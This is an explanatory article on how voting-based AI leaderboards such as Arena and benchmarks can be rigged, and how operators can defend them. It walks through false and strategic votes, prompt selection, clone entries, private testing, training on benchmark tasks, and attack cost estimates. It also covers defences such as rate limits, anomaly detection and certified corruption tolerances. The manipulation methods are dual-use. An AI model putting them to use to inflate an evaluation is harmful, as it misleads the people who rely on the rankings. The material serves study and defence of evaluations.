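Small gaps in score can decide these bets. On 24 November 2026, three Google models held the top places, with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523. An 11-point lead means the first model would beat the second in only about 51.6% of their head-to-head comparisons. Kalshi's contracts each name one model, so a trader could win or lose because of that gap. Polymarket's contracts name a company, and on the same day a bet on Anthropic cost about 1.45 cents. If enough contracts had been for sale at that price, $1,000 would have bought about 69,000, which would have paid about $69,000 if an Anthropic model had finished first.

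A trader needs to move the ranking only briefly, around the time the market checks it. For the December contracts, Kalshi checks it at 10 a.m. New York time on the 31st and Polymarket checks it at noon. The film critic who rated last kept an advantage only until someone else rated, but a trader has no reason to care how the ranking changes after the check.

### How a vote between two models can lift a third

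Since nobody can exaggerate a pairwise vote, a strategic voter has to vote more often, vote only on certain pairs, or choose requests that suit a favourite model.

Votes on pairs that don't include the favourite can also help it, because of a link between the Bradley-Terry model and the Borda count. Fleisig and colleagues credit this link to a 2024 paper by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. The link is easiest to see when every pair of models is compared equally often.

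1. The software looks for the strengths that fit the votes best. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins.
2. A stronger model has a better chance than a weaker one against every opponent they share, so the stronger model also has more predicted wins in total.
3. Ranking the models by strength is therefore the same as ranking them by total wins.
4. The Borda count also adds up wins, since each point stands for one item that a voter ranks lower.

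Suppose three models, A, B and C, are compared in pairs, with 100 votes per pair. A beats B 48 times, A beats C 60 times, and B beats C 58 times. B leads with 110 total wins to A's 108. Now suppose three of the voters who preferred B's answer to C's want A to rank first, so they vote for C instead. B falls to 107 wins and A moves into first place, although no result involving A has changed and B still beats A 52 to 48.

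On the Elo scale used in chess, B leads A by about 5 points before the false votes and trails A by about 2 points after them.

Someone who can enter models could get the same result without casting a false vote, by adding copies of C. A does better than B against C, so each extra copy gives A 60 wins and B 58. A and B tie with one extra copy, and A leads with two.

| Model | Wins with honest votes | Wins after three false votes for C over B | Wins with honest votes and two copies of C |
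|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 + 60 = 108 | 48 + 60 = 108 | 48 + 3 × 60 = 228 |
| B | 52 + 58 = 110 | 52 + 55 = 107 | 52 + 3 × 58 = 226 |

False votes between A and B work faster. Each one adds a win for A and takes one from B, so two would have been enough. But a voter can't choose which models appear. A is in two thirds of the battles when there are three models, but only 1% when there are 200, so a voter who skips the battles without A wastes most of the effort.

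On real leaderboards, some pairs of models meet far more often than others, so total wins no longer determine the ranking. A vote between two models can still change a third model's position.

### Adding false votes to old data

To estimate how many votes an attacker would need, researchers have added false votes to Arena's released votes and recalculated the ranking. They did not try to change the live rankings.

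A voter who wants to help one model has to recognise its answers, and hiding the models' names does not reliably prevent this. Huang, Nasr and colleagues could tell a chosen model's answers from others with more than 95% accuracy for most models they tried. In a small test on answers from the real site, Min, Pang and colleagues identified the model correctly in 328 of 360 cases. Fleisig and colleagues did well with models whose inner workings are public, but with three OpenAI models they were right about 40–50% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses.

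In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated an attacker who votes only when their favoured model seems to be present. They used about 1.7 million past votes and assumed the attacker could recognise that model with 95% accuracy. In their summary, they estimate that changing the ranking takes roughly a thousand votes. The table shows how much this number varied, and how many rounds the attacker had to play to find enough battles that included the model.

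| Change in rank | False votes | Rounds played |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The number of rounds is the better measure of effort. At one round a minute, day and night, 206,000 rounds would take 143 days, so a real attacker would need software or many helpers. The leaderboard's defences against automated voting therefore matter a great deal, but these figures don't account for them.

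Models with many votes were harder to move. GPT-4o, in third place with about 77,500 votes, would have needed 3,125 false votes against it to fall one place. The model at the bottom had only about 2,400 votes, so a few hundred false ones changed its score considerably.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who votes in every round instead. It also used about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. When the favourite is absent, the attacker casts whichever vote helps the favourite most, as the three false votes for C helped A. With 20,000 rigged votes and perfect knowledge of the models' names, the favourites rose by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted falsely only in rounds where the favourite appeared.

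In another test, the favourite never appeared in a rigged battle, but it still rose five or six places. This is strong evidence that the effect in the three-model example also matters on a large leaderboard. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

Min and colleagues write in their summary that rigging "only hundreds of" votes can improve a model's rank, but their main tests used 20,000. They count every round as a vote, so this figure should be compared with the number of rounds in Huang and colleagues' work, not the number of votes. The comparison is still rough, because the models Min and colleagues tried to promote started at about 92nd place on average, and moving up ten places from there is easier than reaching the top five.

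The attacker also did worse with less information. When half of the battles stayed anonymous, the gain fell from about ten places to between four and six. In a more realistic test, with 25 models and software that had to guess the models' names, the average gain was five places for one version of the method and three for the other.

### Choosing the prompts or adding entries

Fleisig and colleagues tested more kinds of manipulation, on just over 100,000 votes for 55 models. In the tests of voting and prompts, they added at most 10,000 votes, or about 10% of the total. The table shows the largest rise of any model.

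| Method | Does it need false votes? | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most helpful vote in every battle | Yes | 20 places |
| Following a simple voting rule | Yes | 15 places |
| Choosing prompts that suit the favourite | No | 15 places |
| Entering up to ten copies of another model | No | 15 places |
| Entering copies and then choosing prompts | No | 45 places |

The most careful voting method raised 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places. Rises of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models just below a group with similar scores were the easiest to move, because a small gain in score carried them past several others. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move.

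*Choosing prompts* lets a voter change the ranking with honest votes. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can write every request in Hungarian and vote for whichever answer is better, without needing to recognise the model. Because every vote is sincere, this isn't strategic rating in the sense used for judging panels, and a rule that rewards honest votes would not stop it.

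In the simulation, Hungarian prompts moved one model, Reka Core, from 33rd place to 18th, and Croatian prompts moved a small Llama model from 38th to 23rd. An organiser might notice an unusual number of Croatian prompts, but supporters could choose a less obvious type of prompt that their model handles well. When Fleisig and colleagues sorted prompts by traits such as whether they involved creativity or mathematics, the largest rise was 14 places.

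The estimated gains from prompts may be too high, because Fleisig and colleagues added copies of old battles rather than collecting new answers in each language. They included any language with at least 20 battles. A model can win most of 20 battles by luck, and copying those battles thousands of times then gives it a high score. With fresh prompts, the model would probably win less often. Their analysis fits this explanation, since models tended to rise further when the chosen language had fewer battles to copy.

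*Adding entries* usually raised a model by one to seven places, though one model rose from 19th to 4th. This method is for developers rather than ordinary voters, because it requires getting extra models onto the leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues assumed that each copy would get exactly the same results as the original.

Honest entries can have a similar effect. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models from the data, others moved by up to four places relative to one another. The presence of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been in more battles than any other model, raised six models by one to three places. Removing an equal number of random battles also changed the ranking, but that explained only part of the movement.

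The 45-place rise comes from combining extra entries with chosen prompts, without any false votes. It is the result for the most affected model, and only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten places.

Fleisig and colleagues varied the amount of data from a quarter to twice the original and found that the number of votes needed to raise a model's ranking grew roughly in proportion to the total. Arena's text leaderboard has more than five million votes. If the same proportion holds there, a rise that took 2,000 votes in the simulation would take about 100,000. Some of Arena's specialised leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the simulation did.

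### When a handful of votes decides first place

Some much smaller numbers come from asking instead how many votes someone would have to change if they could pick any votes in the data. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, without refitting the whole ranking each time.

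A vote has more influence if it was surprising. If the fitted strengths gave the winner of a battle a 20% chance of winning, the result differs from the prediction by 0.8. If they gave it an 80% chance, the difference is only 0.2, and removing that vote would change the strengths about a quarter as much, other things being equal. A vote also has more influence if there are few other battles from which to estimate the two models' strengths. Oyarhoseini and colleagues change the most influential votes first, then refit the ranking to check the effect.

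The table shows how many changes it took to put a different entry first. When adding votes, the researchers could choose both the pair and the winner. They stopped if changing 5% of the data was not enough.

| Data | Comparisons | Votes or results reversed | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 64 models | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Arena for models that interpret images | 29,849 | 25 | 50 | More than 5% |
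| Arena for web development | 10,501 | 12 | 179 | More than 5% |
| MT-Bench, with human judges | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | More than 5% |
| Basketball teams in the NBA | 109,892 | 15 | 24 | 55 |

Reversing three of 57,477 votes was enough to change the top-ranked model, which mostly shows that the top two models were almost tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose those three votes with full knowledge of the data, and an ordinary voter cannot reverse other people's votes. Similarly, reversing 15 basketball games would change which team comes first, but that is not evidence either way about whether anyone fixed a game.

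The nine added votes are closer to what an attacker could do, but the attacker would have to wait for the right models to appear. With 64 models there are 2,016 possible pairs, so if all nine votes had to be on one particular pair and every pair was equally likely, the attacker would need about 18,000 rounds on average.

Leaderboards publish a margin of error around each score, and two models whose margins overlap may be equally good, so a cautious reader would not treat a narrow lead as a win. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore also counted how many changes it took to swap two neighbours and separate their margins completely. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as a swap alone. In the Arena data, reversing one vote swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but separating their margins as well took 12 reversed votes.

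They also compared their method with Min and colleagues' in simulations where random pairs arrived one after another. To move a chosen model into or out of a top group, such as the top ten, their method needed about 74 votes on average, compared with about 92 for Min and colleagues'. An attacker who knows which votes matter can therefore use about a fifth fewer votes. An organiser could use the same calculation to find rankings that depend on very few votes, and collect more votes before publishing them.

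The organiser's decisions can change the ranking more than a few votes can. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and all its battles from the Arena data, 28 other models changed rank, and one moved ten places.

### Looking for false votes on the live site

There is little public evidence that anyone has rigged Arena's live ranking with votes. The site's operators said in early 2025, in a note in Huang and colleagues' paper, that they knew of no attempts to manipulate it. But most of the betting described above came later, and the operators could have missed earlier attempts.

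In September 2025, LMArena began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It described these votes as arbitrary rather than based on the quality of the answers. That description would fit both attackers and bored visitors who click at random. An outsider who claimed to have rigged the ranking would find it hard to prove, because only the company knows which votes it counted.

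Arena could better detect manipulation by traders by comparing votes on the leading models shortly before and shortly after a prediction market's deadline. Visitors' tastes have no reason to change at noon on the last day of the month, so a shift in votes that disappeared after the deadline would suggest that traders had caused it. The comparison would need many months of data, because a new model or a burst of publicity could also change the votes in any one month. None of the studies above makes this comparison.

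They don't look for compensatory voting either. A visitor who thinks a model's rank is too high might vote against it even when its answer is better, as Amazon shoppers did with reviews they thought ranked too high. A fan who suspects rivals of cheating might do the same to restore a fair result. Both would first have to recognise the model, which makes casual compensation harder than it was on Amazon. If the rivals weren't cheating, the fan's votes would themselves distort the ranking.

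### Testing many versions in private

The best-documented strategic behaviour on the live site is developers choosing which models to enter. Developers can test unreleased models there under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had tested many versions privately and were free to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The findings draw on more than two million comparisons, according to The Decoder.

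Publishing only the best result can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model, and each gets 3,000 votes. Luck typically moves each score by about 6 points in either direction. The highest of the ten scores will be about 10 points too high on average. With 50 copies, the highest will be about 14 points too high.

Singh and colleagues used simulations to estimate this advantage at about 100 points for ten versions, according to a summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive.

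LMArena's figure is close to what luck alone would produce. To gain 100 points from ten versions, a developer would need versions whose scores typically differ by about 65 points. That is far more than luck can explain when each version has thousands of votes, so visitors would have to like some versions more than others. The highest score would then be mostly deserved, and LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is a good thing.

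But even 11 points can matter for a while, since that was the gap between first and second place on 24 November 2026. Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference could be due to chance. That is a fair defence of the measurement, but a company that could publish only the higher score would benefit even if the difference was due to chance.

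LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, a smaller developer, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The policy still helps large companies more because, as LMArena acknowledged, larger labs develop more models and so submit more.

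The amount of data that developers receive is also in dispute. Singh and colleagues found that closed models appeared in more battles than open ones. OpenAI and Google received more than 39% of the data between them, while 83 open-weight models shared less than 30%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. A developer with more votes can learn more about what visitors like and train for it. In one experiment, training on Arena data improved a model's result by 112%. LMArena pointed out that this result came from a fixed test of 500 questions with an AI judge, not from the live site.

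Private testing becomes more misleading when the public doesn't get the version that won. In April 2025, Willison quoted LMArena's statement that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. In response, LMArena changed its own rules, added the downloadable version, and released more than 2,000 battles so that the public could judge the answers themselves.

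In September 2025, the company began putting a "preliminary" label on any model it had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has collected enough new votes from the public. This deals with lucky scores, because luck doesn't carry over to new votes, but not with models trained to please the site's visitors, since new visitors will probably like them too.

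## Protecting an AI leaderboard

An operator's first defences usually make false votes harder to cast. Later ones restrict which models developers can enter, or change the formula that turns votes into scores. All of them leave some attacks possible, so an operator may also want to calculate how many false votes it would take to overturn each published lead.

### Raising the price of a false vote

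Huang, Nasr and colleagues split the cost of rigging a leaderboard into three parts:

cost = detector + accounts × price per account + rounds × price per round

The detector, the software that recognises the favourite model's answers, costs about $440 to build, by one estimate. On a site with no defences, the attacker needs only one account and each round is almost free, so the whole attack costs little more than the detector.

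Requiring a login makes it harder to create many accounts, because each one needs its own email address, phone number or social media profile. Honest visitors already have these, but they may behave differently when they are not anonymous.

Requiring login works best with a rate limit, which caps the number of rounds per account. In the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, moving a model from fifth place to first took 206,000 rounds. If an account cost $1 and could play 50 rounds, the attacker would need 4,120 accounts and $4,120. The researchers suggest setting the limit near the number of rounds a typical visitor plays, but a limit at the median would restrict the most active half of visitors.

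A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, adds a puzzle-solving service's fee to the attacker's cost for each round. Refusing repeated prompts adds more, because a detector works only for the prompts it was built for. An attacker who can't reuse a prompt has to pay about $2.20 per round for a new detector. The 206,000 rounds would then cost about $453,000, and the 18,000 rounds that moved a model from fifth to fourth would cost about $40,000.

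A developer promoting its own model can avoid this expense by logging the model's answers and looking up the ones that appear on the site, or by hiding a watermark in the answers. The rule also discards votes from honest visitors who type something common. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reports that Arena's published analysis is milder and thins out votes on the 0.1% most repeated prompts. In the paper's data, this removed about 130,000 of 1.8 million votes.

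These prices come from a model of the attacker's expenses, and nobody has checked them against a real attack. When Huang, Nasr and colleagues published their estimates in early 2025, Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and it was adding login and CAPTCHAs.

### Looking for voters who always help one model

An operator can also compare each account's votes with those of ordinary visitors. Suppose ordinary visitors choose a certain model's answer half the time, and one account chooses it ten times out of ten. An honest visitor would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing that. Huang, Nasr and colleagues flag an account if fewer than 1% of honest visitors would have voted so unusually. This test would flag about 10,000 of every million honest visitors.

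In their simulations, the test caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favourite was absent. Attackers who followed the public ranking in those rounds easily escaped detection because their votes looked like everyone else's. The researchers then tried publishing slightly wrong scores so that anyone copying them would stand out. Larger errors exposed more attackers but also moved more models out of their correct positions, which is the harm the test is supposed to prevent.

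Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether an account's votes nearly always improve one model's rank, including its votes between other models. Honest votes between other models should help the favourite about as often as they hurt it. The researchers also recommend stopping visitors from skipping many battles, since skipping lets an attacker concentrate on the battles useful to the attack. They didn't test either measure. A group could evade the account check by spreading its false votes over many accounts, and the check might wrongly flag a visitor who sincerely likes one model's style and votes for it repeatedly.

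### Arena's rules for developers

Since July 2025, Arena has logged changes to its ranking method, including the removal of anomalous votes. Its published policy mostly covers models and sets no requirements for login, bot checks or rate limits, so the cost of attacking the site today is hard to estimate.

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (version of 30 April 2026), limits the leaderboard to models that the public can download or use through an API or an app. A developer can show a score shortly before release if it publicly promises to release the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it has retested it. This rule would have applied to the customised Llama 4 Maverick, although it isn't clear from the policy how Arena would detect a difference.

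A developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. Developers can still test several unreleased versions and withdraw any of them, though Arena puts its "preliminary" label on the one they release. Developers must keep a listed model available for at least 30 days, so they can't enter one briefly just for publicity.

Arena's current wording also limits the list to "first-party foundation models", meaning models from the company that built them. This makes it harder for outsiders to add copies of someone else's model, but a company can still list several near-identical versions of its own.

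### Why a copy is a second lottery ticket

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that such versions can help a company even if every vote is honest and every score is public. As in private testing, the company can advertise whichever copy happened to score highest.

Suppose ten companies each enter one model, and all ten models are equally good. Each company has a 10% chance of coming first. If one company enters a second copy of its model, its chance rises to 2 in 11, or 18%. With five copies in total, it rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

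Submitting a copy of a model also gives every other model a new opponent, which can help or hurt the copy's maker. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes. A maker then benefits from submitting another copy of any model with a realistic chance of winning a leaderboard the maker cares about, unless the maker is almost certain to win anyway.

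A simulation estimated the gain by treating Arena's scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality and generating new votes. On the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, one extra copy raised some models by about eight places on average. These leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes for the average pair of models, so luck could change the rankings a lot. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard. They were also small for the top models, which have fewer places to gain and fewer rivals with similar scores.

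### Making developers choose a winner in advance

An operator could try to ban copies, but a developer can make two versions just different enough to pass inspection. Hays and colleagues propose a rule, *You-Rank-We-Rank*, that doesn't require the operator to recognise copies.

1. Each developer ranks its own models from best to worst.
2. The operator calculates scores from the votes in the usual way.
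3. No model may score higher than a model its developer ranked above it. If it does, the operator lowers its score to the lowest score among those models.

Suppose a company enters two copies and, before seeing their scores, ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1,500 and the second 1,520, the operator lowers the second to 1,500. If the first scores 1,520 and the second 1,500, both scores stand. In either case, the company's best score is the first copy's score, so entering the second copy doesn't raise it.

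In the simulations, copying gained almost nothing on average under this rule, though a few models in crowded parts of the ranking still rose by up to about two places. The ranking also became more accurate when developers ranked their models correctly, because their knowledge corrected some of the random error in the votes. This advantage remained when developers made moderate mistakes and disappeared only when their rankings were very poor.

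Under the basic rule, if a company confidently but wrongly ranks a model with a true score of 1,450 above one with a true score of 1,550, the better model's score stays near 1,450 however many votes it receives. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest applying the cap only when the two models' margins of error overlap. Once there are enough votes to separate the models, the cap no longer applies and their scores depend only on the votes.

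Some developers would also have a reason to misreport how their own models rank. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open one, but the company can only hope to come first on the leaderboard for open models. If it honestly ranks the closed model on top, an unlucky score for that model would lower the open model's score too. The company can avoid this by ranking the open model first. Applying the cap separately within each leaderboard removes this reason to misreport, but two models will then sometimes appear in one order on one leaderboard and in the opposite order on another.

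A harder problem is that real developers enter models one after another. A company could enter a copy of a model, wait for its score, then enter another copy and rank it above the first, repeating this until a copy scores well by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this unsolved. An operator can't simply forbid developers to rank their new models first, because a developer's newest model is often its best.

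### Weighting groups of prompts

A clone-robust rule doesn't correct for supporters who vote honestly but choose prompts that suit their favourite model. Fleisig and colleagues propose sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight, but they haven't tested this.

Suppose visitors compare models A and B on 900 English prompts and 100 Hungarian ones. A wins 45% of the English comparisons and 80% of the Hungarian ones. A's supporters then submit 900 more Hungarian prompts and vote honestly on them.

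| Weighting | A's share of wins before | A's share of wins after |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote counts equally | 48.5% | 63.4% |
| Each language counts equally | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| English counts for 90%, Hungarian for 10% | 48.5% | 48.5% |

With equal weights for the two languages, the extra prompts change nothing. But A is ahead even without manipulation, because 100 Hungarian prompts count as much as 900 English ones. Each Hungarian vote also has nine times the weight of an English vote, so false votes are more effective in Hungarian. Fixing the weights at each language's normal share of use, as in the last row, avoids both problems here. The operator would need to measure those shares before the manipulation starts.

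Supporters can also choose a kind of prompt that spans several of the operator's groups, such as creative writing in every language. Fleisig and colleagues describe a second formula that avoids fixed groups. It measures how similar prompts and answers are, and gives each additional similar comparison less weight. This formula is also untested, and it may require a lot of computation on a large site.

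### Giving less credit for beating weak models

Adding copies of a weak model works because a Borda count gives the same credit for moving up one place anywhere in the ranking. The *harmonic* version gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, so moving from 55th to 54th adds almost nothing to a model's score.

Fleisig and colleagues cite research comparing two Pacific island states that use these rules in elections. Politicians in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count, have successfully manipulated it with strategic votes and extra candidates. Politicians in Nauru use the same tactics under the harmonic rule, with much less success.

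To adapt the harmonic rule to pairwise votes, Fleisig and colleagues rank the models by their head-to-head results and give more weight to wins by higher-ranked models. If b is the share of harmonic weighting and r is the winner's rank, each win counts for

(1 − b) + b / r

With b = 0.75, a win by the top model counts for 1, by the second for 0.625 and by the tenth for 0.325. The table shows how far added entries could then raise a model in their data on 55 models. The last column, converted from the rank correlation they report, shows how much the new formula changes the ranking when nobody manipulates it.

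| Harmonic share (b) | Largest gain | Average gain | Pairs of models that swap order, out of 1,485 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | About 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | About 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | About 40 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | About 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a share of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. A share of 0.5 looks at least as good, since it lowers both figures and disturbs half as many pairs. The best value may differ on another leaderboard. The experiment covers only added entries, and nobody has yet measured how the formula affects false votes or chosen prompts.

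### When the attacker trains on the test

The best formula depends on what an attacker can do. Benchmarks rank models by their scores on fixed sets of questions, so a developer can cheat by training its model on those questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats each task in a benchmark as a voter and examines how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put its model first.

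They compare four rules. The mean and the median combine a model's scores on all the tasks. Pairwise majority puts a model first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks. Mean win rate is the share of other models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged across tasks. The table shows the share of tasks needed for the median model. MMLU has 57 school, university and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has 24 reasoning tasks.

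| Rule | MMLU, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 54% |
| Median | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

The mean is vulnerable because a few large improvements can make up for many small deficits. Suppose a model averages 60% over ten tasks and the leader averages 70%, so the model is 100 points behind in total. If it scores 20% on two of the tasks, training on those two can add 160 points. Under mean win rate, a perfect score on a task is worth no more than narrowly beating every rival on it, so the developer has to cheat on more tasks.

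Without ties, mean win rate gives the same ranking as the Borda count, which is easy to manipulate in an arena. The two results are compatible because the attackers have different powers. In an arena, a voter can lower a rival's ranking, and a developer may be able to add weak entries. Here the developer can only improve one model's results. Mean win rate still depends on which models are included, so HELM, a Stanford project that compares language models, replaced it with a mean score on one of its leaderboards in 2025. Pairwise majority compares any two models without this dependence, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

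Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task always produces a perfect score and never harms performance elsewhere. Real cheating would usually achieve less, so a developer would probably need more tasks than the table suggests. They also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks to cheat on under the Borda count can be extremely hard for a computer. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, since ordinary software found the exact answer for every model in both benchmarks.

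### How many false votes a lead can survive

An operator can't be sure these defences have kept out every false vote. Khosravi and Huo propose publishing each claimed lead with its *corruption tolerance*, the number of forged or altered votes it is guaranteed to withstand. Their method uses an imaginary gambler who bets on the leading model before every vote.

Suppose A has beaten B in 55% of 5,000 votes, with no ties. That is 2,750 wins and 2,250 losses.

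1. The gambler starts with $1 and uses a bet size of 0.1. Each win for A multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, and each loss multiplies it by 0.95.
2. If A is no better than B, the bets don't favour the gambler. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. With a 5% error rate, reaching $20 is therefore enough evidence that A is better, provided all the votes are real.
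3. After these 5,000 votes the gambler has about $141 million. The natural logarithm of that amount is easier to work with:

   2,750 × ln(1.05) + 2,250 × ln(0.95) = 18.76

4. Subtracting ln(20), which is about 3, leaves 15.77. This is the evidence A can afford to lose.
5. A forged win for A can have multiplied the money by at most 1.05, so it accounts for at most ln(1.05) = 0.0488 of the evidence. Dividing 15.77 by 0.0488 and rounding down gives 323.
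6. Turning a loss into a win replaces a factor of 0.95 with one of 1.05. This accounts for ln(1.05/0.95) = 0.1001, and dividing 15.77 by that gives 157.

The operator can then announce that A is better than B unless more than 323 of the votes were forged. That limit drops to 157 if attackers may also have altered votes. A forged vote is one that would not otherwise exist, such as a vote from a fake account. A real visitor who votes honestly when A wins but lies when A loses is altering votes, so the limit of 157 applies.

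A leads by 500 votes, which would take 500 forged wins to create from a tie. The tolerance for forged wins is lower than 500 because part of any lead may be luck.

The tolerance also depends on the bet size. In this example, a bet of 0.2 would give a tolerance of 231 forged votes, and with a bet of 0.01 the gambler would not reach $20. Khosravi and Huo therefore run 14 bet sizes at once and combine the results.

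The guarantee holds at every moment, even against an attacker who watches the published figures and waits for a close contest. Ordinary margins of error are designed for a single check after a fixed number of votes. To compare the two, Khosravi and Huo resampled real Arena votes on three close pairs of models and added false votes for the slightly weaker model. With an ordinary margin of error recalculated as votes arrived, 100 forged votes cast in one burst put the weaker model ahead in 40% of the replays, and 400 did so in almost all of them. The new method made a false claim in about 1% of replays.

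When the attacker altered 100 votes instead, the ordinary margin and the tolerance for forged votes failed every time, while the tolerance for altered votes still failed in only about 1% of cases. An operator who publishes the larger number because it looks more impressive can therefore give a false guarantee.

### Tolerances on real Arena votes

Khosravi and Huo also calculated tolerances from 1.8 million Arena votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. About 36% of these were ties, which leave the gambler's money unchanged. The table shows five pairs, with a tie counted as half a win.

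| Leader and rival | Votes on the pair | Leader's share | Forged votes withstood | Altered votes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B over Llama 3 8B | 14,858 | 57.7% | 2,056 | 1,009 |
| Claude 3 Opus over Llama 3 70B | 11,971 | 55.4% | 1,053 | 517 |
| Llama 3 70B over Reka Core | 8,446 | 51.8% | 80 | 39 |
| Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4 (January 2024) | 7,190 | 51.5% | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo over Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | 50.5% | Not certified | Not certified |

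These figures apply to a single pair tested alone. A leaderboard orders thousands of pairs at once, and some of those orders will look convincing by luck, so certifying all of them together takes more evidence. GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood 53 forged votes when tested alone, but Khosravi and Huo could not certify it when they tested all pairs together. Under that stricter standard, using the last 120 days of votes, they could certify an order for 613 of the 1,963 pairs that had been compared directly. The same standard would reduce the tolerance in the 5,000-vote example from 323 to about 124.

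Private testing similarly lowers the tolerance. In the example, it would fall from 323 to 255 if A were the best of 27 versions that its developer had tried against B. An operator can make this correction only if the developer declares the number of versions in advance.

Each tolerance is calculated from only the votes between the two models, so false votes between other models can't inflate it. But it also ignores useful indirect evidence, such as A's results against opponents that usually beat B. The basic claim is also weaker than it sounds, because it means only that A had an advantage at some point. Khosravi and Huo offer a second version for the claim that A has been ahead on average so far. For the pairs that withstood more than 500 forged votes, its tolerances were 3–9% lower than the first version's.

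The number of false votes a leaderboard can tolerate means little unless we also know what each one costs an attacker. Suppose a leaderboard has five million votes, and 5,000 of them compare A with B. That pair appears about once in every 1,000 rounds, so an attacker would need about 323,000 rounds to forge 323 votes on it. If the site refused repeated prompts and each round cost $2.20, the attack would cost about $710,000. If the site had no defences, the attacker would need little beyond the $440 detector and time to cast the same number of votes.

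Casting doubt on a real lead may take fewer forged votes than creating a false one. In the Arena data, 1,986 forged votes against Llama 3 70B would have been enough to remove its certified lead over Llama 3 8B.

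## Collecting human comparisons to train a model

A false comparison in training data can change what a model tells everyone who uses it, whereas a false vote on a leaderboard changes only the model's rank. But paid raters make most of these comparisons, and they have less reason than a leaderboard trader to misreport.

### What labelers and users want

Most paid labelers want to earn money and keep getting work. The Chinese news report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) describes Katya, a writer who took work with Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. About 30,000 people work through Mercor each week. Katya wrote sample questions, ideal answers and marking criteria, and later graded a chatbot's conversations with real users. On her first project, which stopped two days after she started, nobody told her whose model she was training or why, and managers called the developer only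 "the client".

Labelers may not know whether their judgments train anything. Americans who rated Google's AI through a contractor earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. Google said the ratings helped measure its systems but did not directly affect its models.

The misconduct reporters have uncovered fits these motives. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into Scale AI, another data company. According to internal documents, contributors to a Google project submitted gibberish, wrong information and AI-written text between March 2023 and April 2024, and many still got paid. Scale AI disputed the story and said it removed spam before delivering the data. More recently, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI contractors lost their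 jobs for using AI to do their training work.

These people were saving effort rather than rating strategically, though their work may still have been worthless. There is no well-documented public case of a paid labeler giving false answers to steer a model in a live training pipeline. Such a case would be hard to spot, since honest labelers often prefer different answers and developers seldom publish which labeler chose which answer.

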